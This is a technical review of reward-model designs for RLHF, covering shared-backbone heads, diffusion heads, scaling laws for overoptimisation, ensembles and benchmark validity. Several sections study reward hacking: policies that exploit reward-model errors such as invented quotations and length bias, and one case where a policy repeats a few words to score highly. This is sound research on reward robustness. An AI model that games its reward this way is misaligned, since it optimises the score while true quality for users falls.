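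Hydra-RLHF also merges the reference model and the reward model. Before PPO, Santacroce and colleagues finetune one model with two heads, one for predicting the next token and one for the reward. The loss is the usual next-token loss on the preferred response plus 0.1 times the Bradley–Terry loss. During PPO, this model's weights are frozen, and the policy and the value function each have a set of adapters. With all adapters off, the two heads give the reference probabilities and the reward. A single pass can produce both because the heads use the same hidden states.

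The table shows measurements for Llama 7B on questions from StackExchange, per 80 GB GPU. The figures for full finetuning are estimates.

| Method | Batch size | Memory for models | Total memory | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, full finetuning | 1 | 112 GB | 220 GB | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53 GB | 68 GB | 18.8 |
| Hydra, one adapter set | 4 | 14 GB | 68 GB | 5.0 |
| Hydra, two adapter sets | 4 | 16 GB | 71 GB | 6.5 |

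Hydra with two adapter sets is almost three times as fast as LoRA PPO because it frees 37 GB of memory, which makes room for a batch of four instead of one. The larger batch, rather than any reduction in scoring work, cuts generation and scoring from 17.2 to 4.9 seconds per sample. The time for updating the weights stays about the same.

Whether quality suffered depended on model size. Santacroce and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the methods' responses on four datasets for Llama 7B and two for OPT 1.3B. The table gives average win rates.

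| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning, before PPO | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary finetuning, then LoRA PPO | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Two-headed finetuning, before PPO | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Hydra PPO, one adapter set | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| Hydra PPO, two adapter sets | 55.5 | 52.3 |

In the 7B model, learning both tasks at once does no harm, and PPO afterwards works better than usual, which Santacroce and colleagues attribute to a more accurate reward model. In the 1.3B model, the two-headed finetuning lowers the score by 5.6 points, and PPO recovers only part of the difference. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity for both tasks. In both models, sharing one adapter set between the policy and the value function works worse than using two sets.

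Hydra requires preference pairs for the finetuning stage, where ordinary example answers are normally enough. It also ties the reward model to the policy's starting weights, so improving one means retraining both. A third adapter set for the reward would avoid this. It would take up little memory, and the developer could replace it without changing the policy. But scoring and the reference would then need separate passes.

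### New heads on a finished reward model

ArmoRM and the Diffusion Reward Models reuse a reward model instead of a policy. Both start from FsfairX, the Llama 3 8B reward model whose scoring speed Wang and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues report that ArmoRM learned from 569,000 responses, each rated on some of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Its head predicts a score for each attribute, and a gate weights the scores to combine them into a single reward.

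The diffusion head instead represents a distribution of possible rewards. During training, it learns to predict the random noise added to a reward label, given the noisy label and the frozen model's hidden state. A response's score is the mean of 32 samples from the distribution. Wang and colleagues trained one version on ArmoRM's ratings and another on 273,000 preference pairs. The pairs have no reward labels, so the second version uses artificial labels that are 1 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. It also uses a Bradley–Terry loss.

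| Head on FsfairX | RewardBench 2 | RMB | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scalar head | 62.9 | 70.2 | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 64.6 | 62.3 |
| Diffusion head, ratings | 65.6 | 78.0 | 66.2 |
| Diffusion head, preference pairs | 65.7 | 78.2 | 65.8 |

ArmoRM's head improves the score on RewardBench 2 but lowers the average by two points. The diffusion heads raise the average by 1.5 to 1.9 points, mostly because of RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. They beat the original head by an average of only 0.2 to 0.8 points on the other five scores.

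Taking several samples also gives an estimate of uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of decisions in which the top two candidates overlapped most, accuracy on five best-of-N tasks rose by an average of 2.8 points. They then used the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning. Its score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, rose from 59.4 to 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with the diffusion head trained on ratings.

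Earlier training on preference pairs had already reshaped FsfairX's hidden states, and its original linear head alone averages 64.3. The new heads benefit from that earlier training, so these results don't prove that a good head on an ordinary frozen language model is enough. To test that, a developer would have to put the same diffusion head on Llama 3 8B Instruct and train it on the same data.

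### Stored hidden states for research without GPUs

Researchers who compare training methods need many small experiments more than they need the best possible reward model. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reusing Embeddings* that these researchers should run the language model once, publish its hidden states and train reward models on those, so that others can repeat the experiments.

Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B write ten responses to each of 40,000 prompts for helpfulness and another 40,000 for harmlessness. Gemma 2B then turned each response into a vector with 2,048 entries. They used an existing strong reward model instead of human annotators and made some of its labels wrong on purpose, with error rates from 5% to 45%. Their own reward models were a small neural network with under 600,000 weights and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

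Training on 10,000 samples and testing on 4,000 took 8 seconds for LightGBM and 28 seconds for the neural network, both on a CPU. Neither time includes computing the hidden states. A rank-8 LoRA reward model on Gemma 2B took 79 minutes on a V100 GPU.

The saving is largest in testing. Sun and colleagues calculate that a best-of-500 test with 2,000 prompts, three policies and two tasks requires six million passes through a reward model, which would take more than 100 GPU-hours for a 2B model. With stored states, scoring the million responses from one policy on one task takes about a minute.

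The small models were more accurate than reward models built on GPT-2 in every setting. They matched the Gemma 2B LoRA model on harmlessness, and matched or beat it when labels were few or unreliable. On helpfulness, the LoRA model was more accurate and improved more with additional and cleaner labels.

There are two reasons for caution. A reward model's labels are probably more regular than human annotators' labels, and therefore easier to learn. A training method that works well on fixed vectors may also behave differently when the whole backbone is also trained, so a promising result still has to be confirmed on a full reward model.

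Sun and colleagues also write that the vectors are a by-product of generation and require no extra computation. That is true when Gemma 2B scores its own responses, but a response from Llama 3 8B needs a separate pass through Gemma.

### What happens when the policy changes

A head is fitted to the hidden states it was trained on, so SWIFT needs new training for each language model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the extra training negligible. That is reasonable for best-of-N sampling with a fixed policy, since 48,000 short solutions and a quick training run are enough.

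A reward head attached to the policy reads hidden states from a model that changes at every step of reinforcement learning. If an update moves a text's hidden state from h to h + Δ, the score from a linear head with weights w changes by w · Δ, so the reward for the same text drifts for reasons unrelated to quality. A developer can avoid this by attaching the head to the reference model, whose weights don't change. Training with a KL penalty already runs the reference model on each response, so the head would add almost no computation. It would still have the limits of any reward model with a frozen backbone.

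Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, take the opposite approach and adapt the reward model to the policy. Their method, R2M, keeps a full reward model, which in the main experiments is the 8B Skywork-V2 model built on Llama 3.1. A cross-attention layer adds information from the policy's final hidden states for the whole text to the reward model's last hidden state. The scoring head reads a mixture of the original and enriched states, and the enriched state's share grows during training.

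After each policy update, R2M trains only the cross-attention layer and the scoring head. In each group, it labels the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then applies the Bradley–Terry loss. A second term, with a weight of 0.3, favors less uniform scores within a group. This training uses no new human labels.

The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with the mean of the other rewards in its group. The chat policy is Llama 3 8B, and its figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The summarisation policy is Pythia 2.8B.

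| Reward model during training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary, scoring head updated | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M, never updated | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M, updated at each step | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating only the scoring head improved results in chat but lowered the summarisation score by more than eight points, so following the policy does not always help. The policy's hidden states seem to make the difference. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the chat score was 25.4.

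The reward model's accuracy on test pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. That is a surprisingly large gain for a model that labels its own training data. When the reward model scores a poor response highest, the update strengthens the mistake, and when two responses are equally good, the update still drives their scores apart. The policy also trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, so a test on preference data from another source would be more convincing.

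R2M only partly reuses a running model. It uses hidden states that the policy has already computed, but the 8B reward model still has to process every response.

### Errors that the scorer and the policy may share

Suppose a policy has learned the wrong year for a treaty. It gives that year in most of its responses, and its hidden states look the same as when it states a fact correctly. A head that has learned to reward those states will also reward the wrong year. In best-of-N sampling, drawing more samples wouldn't fix the error, and reinforcement learning would make the policy more likely to give the wrong year. A reward model with different pretraining might have learned the right one.

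This argument is about how such heads work, and the experiments with SWIFT and Q-Probe test it only indirectly. Guo and colleagues combined SWIFT's scores with those of separate reward models. Accuracy rose on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but hardly at all on MATH. They suggest that the two kinds of scorer catch different errors, which is probably right for the first two datasets. But almost any two imperfect scorers make partly different errors, so the gain doesn't show that SWIFT shares the policy's errors.

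Q-Probe's results put an upper bound on the loss from scoring errors that the head shares with the policy. On MBPP, choosing among 48 programs with the head solved 46% of the problems, while a perfect choice would have solved 76%. The 30-point gap includes all scoring errors, whether or not the policy shares them. R2M's overall accuracy on UltraFeedback doesn't separate shared errors from other errors either.

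To measure this directly, a researcher would train one head on policy A's hidden states and another on policy B's, using the same texts and labels, and then check whether each head overrates its own policy's mistakes more than the other head does. The heads train in seconds, so most of the time would go to running both models over the texts.

Choosing an unrelated reward model as a remedy has a drawback, because Malik and colleagues found that PPO works better when the reward model and the policy share a lineage. Another option is to combine two scorers, which doesn't require running both on every candidate. With 64 candidates, a head on the policy's states could pick the best four, and a separate reward model would then score only those. This would catch a shared error only if at least one of the four candidates was free of it.

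## Which designs hold up when a policy is optimised against them?

A reward model's errors matter more during optimisation than on a benchmark. A benchmark contains responses collected in advance, so a rare error lowers accuracy only slightly. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning favour whatever the reward model scores highest, including the responses it overrates. The score can therefore keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

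Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented quotation and have a true quality of −3. The quality of the other 99% follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reward model A gives these ordinary responses their true quality as a score, but gives every response with an invented quotation a 6. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so A's pairwise accuracy is 98%. Reward model B scores every response, including those with invented quotations, at its true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its pairwise accuracy is about 75%.

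| N | Chance of at least one invented quotation | A: average score of its pick | A: true quality of its pick | B: true quality of its pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 4.1 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 92% | 5.8 | −2.6 | 2.0 |

With four samples, A chooses better than B. With 256 samples, A nearly always picks an invented quotation, and its own scores don't show the problem. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it trains the policy to invent quotations more often.

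### Reward model size

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how overoptimisation depends on reward model size. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as a "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies were GPT-3-style decoders with a scalar head and between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

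They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own coefficients α and β. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. In best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold score of α²/(4β). In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a gold score of β times that distance.

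Larger proxies had a lower β with both methods. In best-of-N, α also changed with size, but in reinforcement learning it was nearly the same for all sizes, so almost all of the benefit of a larger proxy came from its lower β. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. If α is 1 in reinforcement learning, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the best gold score from 1.8 to 3.1.

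Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still fit when they checked it with up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues explain α and β by two kinds of error, which correspond to reward models B and A in the example. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true quality rises by a fixed fraction of the score:

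$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

For B this fraction is one half. Such noise makes optimisation less effective but can't make quality fall. Quality falls only with an error like A's, where the score stops tracking quality in unusual responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better, which then rewards length far beyond the point where it helps. They think errors of this kind account for most of β, which would mean that larger reward models remain reliable further from their training data.

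With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while four times as much data raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

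Their formula also suggests that retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning would help. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise it from 1.8 to about 4.3. This figure is optimistic because the formula must break down at small distances. The result still favours designs that are quick to retrain, such as a head or an adapter, provided the developer can get labels for the policy's new responses.

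These experiments compare different sizes of one design. The gold model and the proxies have the same architecture, so they may share errors that human annotators would notice. If so, overoptimisation against real preferences would be worse than the curves suggest.

### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They fully finetuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70B gold reward model. They used each finetuned model to choose among N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The highest gold score that a reward model reached at any N grew roughly with √(log m), where m is the number of training pairs.

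This growth is very slow. Adding 27,000 pairs to an initial 3,000 raises √(log m) by 0.38, and adding another 270,000 raises it by only 0.34.

The rule comes from a simplified model in which response qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In that model, no method can improve average quality by more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pm)\}}$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits how selective the policy can be, and m limits how much it can know about which responses are good. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula doesn't give a usable value of K, but it does show how K should change. In best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so ten times as many training pairs justify about ten times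 as many samples.

For accurate labels, √(log m) explains 97% to 99% of the variation in peak scores, but the exact form is still uncertain. For the 0.6B model, log m fits almost equally well, and with noisy labels it fits slightly better. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the smallest set of 600 pairs covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more pairs. They didn't train a policy, but they got similar results when they reweighted the stored responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

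Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Small reward models may have the same weakness, since OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model also seemed to rely on length.

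### Protecting the hidden states

Changing the training loss can help without a larger model. Yang and colleagues compared GRM, which is trained to keep predicting text while it learns to score, with an ordinary reward model. They trained both with LoRA on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7B gold model, and a Gemma 2B policy generated the responses.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 405 responses, the ordinary reward model built on Mistral 7B reached a gold score of only about 0.5, while GRM on the same backbone reached 1.5. With some of the ordinary models, the gold score stalled or fell once the KL divergence passed 4 (about 150 samples), although the scores those models assigned kept rising.

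The difference appeared sooner under PPO, where the ordinary models' gold scores began to fall early in training while GRM's gold score rose along with its own score. GPT-4o compared the final policies' answers to 100 prompts. With Gemma 2B as the reward model's backbone, it picked the GRM-trained policy's answer 68 times and the other policy's 27 times, with five ties. With Mistral 7B, the result was 73 to 21, with six ties. Both margins are far larger than chance would explain.

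When Yang and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, most of the other reward models overoptimised more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not drop much afterwards. Label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence and is commonly used for unreliable labels, did worse than the ordinary loss in both best-of-N and PPO.

The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy was unusually free to exploit the reward model. A developer who uses a penalty or stops early would probably see a smaller difference. The gold model was also built on Mistral 7B, so it may share errors with the 7B proxies. That could make both 7B reward models look better than they are, but it doesn't explain why GRM did so much better than the ordinary one.

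### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they don't all overrate the same response. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of building such an ensemble. In the table, k is the number of members, M the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in a head and A the number in a set of adapters. The last two columns apply the paper's formulas to three members built on Llama 3.1 8B, with rank-16 adapters.

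| Ensemble | Parameters | Memory for weights | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | 45 GB | 3 |
| Heads on a shared backbone | M + kL | 15 GB | 1 |
| Adapters and heads on a shared backbone | M + kL + kA | 15.3 GB | 3 |

Adapters save memory but not computation, because each set changes the hidden states and needs its own pass.

Heads on a shared backbone have a different weakness. If the heads are linear and the ensemble averages their scores, then

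$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (w_i \cdot h + b_i) = \bar{w} \cdot h + \bar{b}$$

where the bars mark averages over the heads. The whole ensemble is therefore equivalent to a single reward model with one linear head. Any improvement has to come from the effect of several heads on the backbone during training. With a frozen backbone even that is impossible, and because the training problem is convex, linear heads trained on the same data end up with nearly the same scores anyway. The developer would have to give them different data or different layers to read.

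Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of three reward models with a Llama 7B policy. The ensembles consistently achieved higher win rates than a single reward model, both in best-of-N with 50 to 200 samples and in PPO. Subtracting a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from their average, which penalises responses the models disagree about, worked about as well as using the average alone.

The differences between the three types are much less certain. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, on a scale of 1 to 10.

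| Ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Heads on a shared backbone | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Adapters and heads | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

If the ranges are standard errors, as in the paper's other results, the adapter ensemble's lead of 0.19 over separate models has a standard error of 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance, as could its lead over shared heads. If the ranges are standard deviations over five PPO runs, both leads are a little over two standard errors, which is still weak evidence when comparing three ensembles.

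The first row is also puzzling because Zhang and colleagues write that they couldn't run PPO with separate models because of the memory needed, but describe the MT-Bench scores as results for policies trained with PPO. The adapter ensemble also started from a fully finetuned backbone, so its result doesn't show how an ensemble trained only with LoRA would do.

### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can only remove errors on which its members differ. If each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the average error is

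$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

Averaging three ensemble members removes two thirds of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would remove just 10%.

Ensemble members built on one pretrained backbone are likely to have correlated errors even if their random seeds differ, because the seed changes neither the pretraining nor the preference labels. If pretraining gave an invented quotation and a real one almost the same hidden state, every member starts with the same difficulty telling them apart. Training on the same preference pairs adds other shared errors, such as overrating long answers because annotators favoured them.

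In one of their PPO runs, Yang and colleagues combined three reward models with different seeds by taking the lowest score, so a response could score well only if all three models rated it highly. The policy still learned to answer a question about flying a kite by repeating the same few words. Unless the training run became unstable, all three models must have overrated that text. In best-of-N sampling, the same kind of ensemble improved on a single reward model, though less than GRM did.

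Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differ only in finetuning. They concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Separate pretraining can reduce errors that come from the backbone, but not those that come from shared labels.

Few developers can pretrain several 8B models for an ensemble, but small encoders with different pretraining already exist. Three 400M encoders, such as DeBERTa, ModernBERT and Electra, would together need about 2.4 GB for their weights and less than a sixth of the computation of one 8B reward model. None of these studies tested such an ensemble.

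### When benchmark scores predict results

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts a reward model's usefulness. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT to each prompt in seven benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to select among them. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average benchmark scores of the responses they selected.

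That is a strong correlation, but the 113 models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Sixteen samples are also too few to test a reward model's resistance to overoptimisation. In the invented-quotation example, reward model A was still near its best at sixteen samples.

They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows six of the reward models, all with 8 billion parameters. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different sets of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

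| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu, overtrained | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

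In the first three rows, RewardBench 2 scores differ by 18 points, but PPO results differ by less than one. The overtrained model, which was trained for three epochs at a high learning rate, was as useful in PPO as the best one. Only much worse reward models, some deliberately trained on reversed preferences, led to clearly worse policies. Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty and reported each run's best checkpoint, so their results would not show any overoptimisation later in training.

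The Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores in the table and the worst PPO results. With the combined data, changing only the reward model's starting checkpoint from Tulu 3 SFT to Llama 3.1 Instruct reduced the policy's gain from 6.3 points to 0.4. A second Llama-based run with the same settings gained 1.7 points, so chance doesn't account for the difference. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

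Both checkpoints come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokeniser, so the mismatch comes from their later training. Malik and colleagues left out other model families because PPO is harder to set up when the policy and the reward model use different tokenisers. Their results therefore don't show whether a separate encoder, with different pretraining and a different tokeniser, would do better or worse than the Llama-based models.

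The Llama-based reward models also made the best choices in best-of-16, where the responses came from the same Tulu policy. They could evidently score its normal output well, and did poorly only once training changed that output. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, so PPO may have pushed the policy towards Llama's style without making its answers better. Another possible cause is the value function, which often starts as a copy of the reward model and may have suited the policy less well. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

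The preference data matters for a similar reason. When a reward model is trained from the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, Skywork data gives a higher benchmark score than Tulu data but worse results in both best-of-16 and PPO. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so the Skywork-trained model had to score less familiar material. Li, Fan and colleagues also found that higher benchmark accuracy does not always lead to better best-of-N choices with their multimodal reward models.

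Malik and colleagues also cite a finding that reinforcement learning depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as its accuracy. If the model orders a policy's responses correctly but gives them almost identical scores, the policy learns slowly. Best-of-N is unaffected, since it uses only the order.

### Comparing the four designs directly

None of these studies optimised a policy against all four designs trained on the same preference data. Gao and colleagues varied decoder size, Aouad and colleagues varied the size and training data of fully finetuned models, and Yang and colleagues compared losses with LoRA. None of their reported optimisation tests included a frozen backbone or an encoder, or compared LoRA with full finetuning.

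The closest evidence comes from smaller best-of-N tests. Q-Probe's frozen-backbone head chose better programs than a LoRA reward model, and SWIFT's head outperformed a LoRA-trained one on several tasks with checkable answers. Bansal and colleagues found no clear winner between a RoBERTa encoder and a 7B model with LoRA. These tests used at most 64 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.2. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, gold scores stalled or fell only when the KL divergence exceeded 4, so these tests may have used too few samples to reveal the designs' weaknesses.

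Theory doesn't clearly rank the designs either. A reward model with a frozen backbone is less accurate on familiar data, which should make optimising against it less effective, but training can't distort the backbone's features. GRM's results suggest that preserving features reduces overoptimisation, although GRM still changes the backbone. An encoder can compare all parts of a response with one another, but its small size may make it rely more on simple cues such as length.

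A direct test would not need much compute. A researcher could label one set of pairs with a 70B gold model, train all four designs on it, and have each choose among the same stored responses. With 128 prompts and 8,192 responses each, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, there would be about a million responses to score. If they averaged 500 tokens including the prompt, scoring them on one GPU at the speed assumed in the cost estimates would take about 5.5 hours for each of the three 8B designs, 17 minutes for the encoder and 51 hours for the gold model. The total would be roughly three GPU-days, not counting the time to generate the responses. Training policies with PPO would take far more compute, since each of Malik and colleagues' runs took two days on 16 GPUs.
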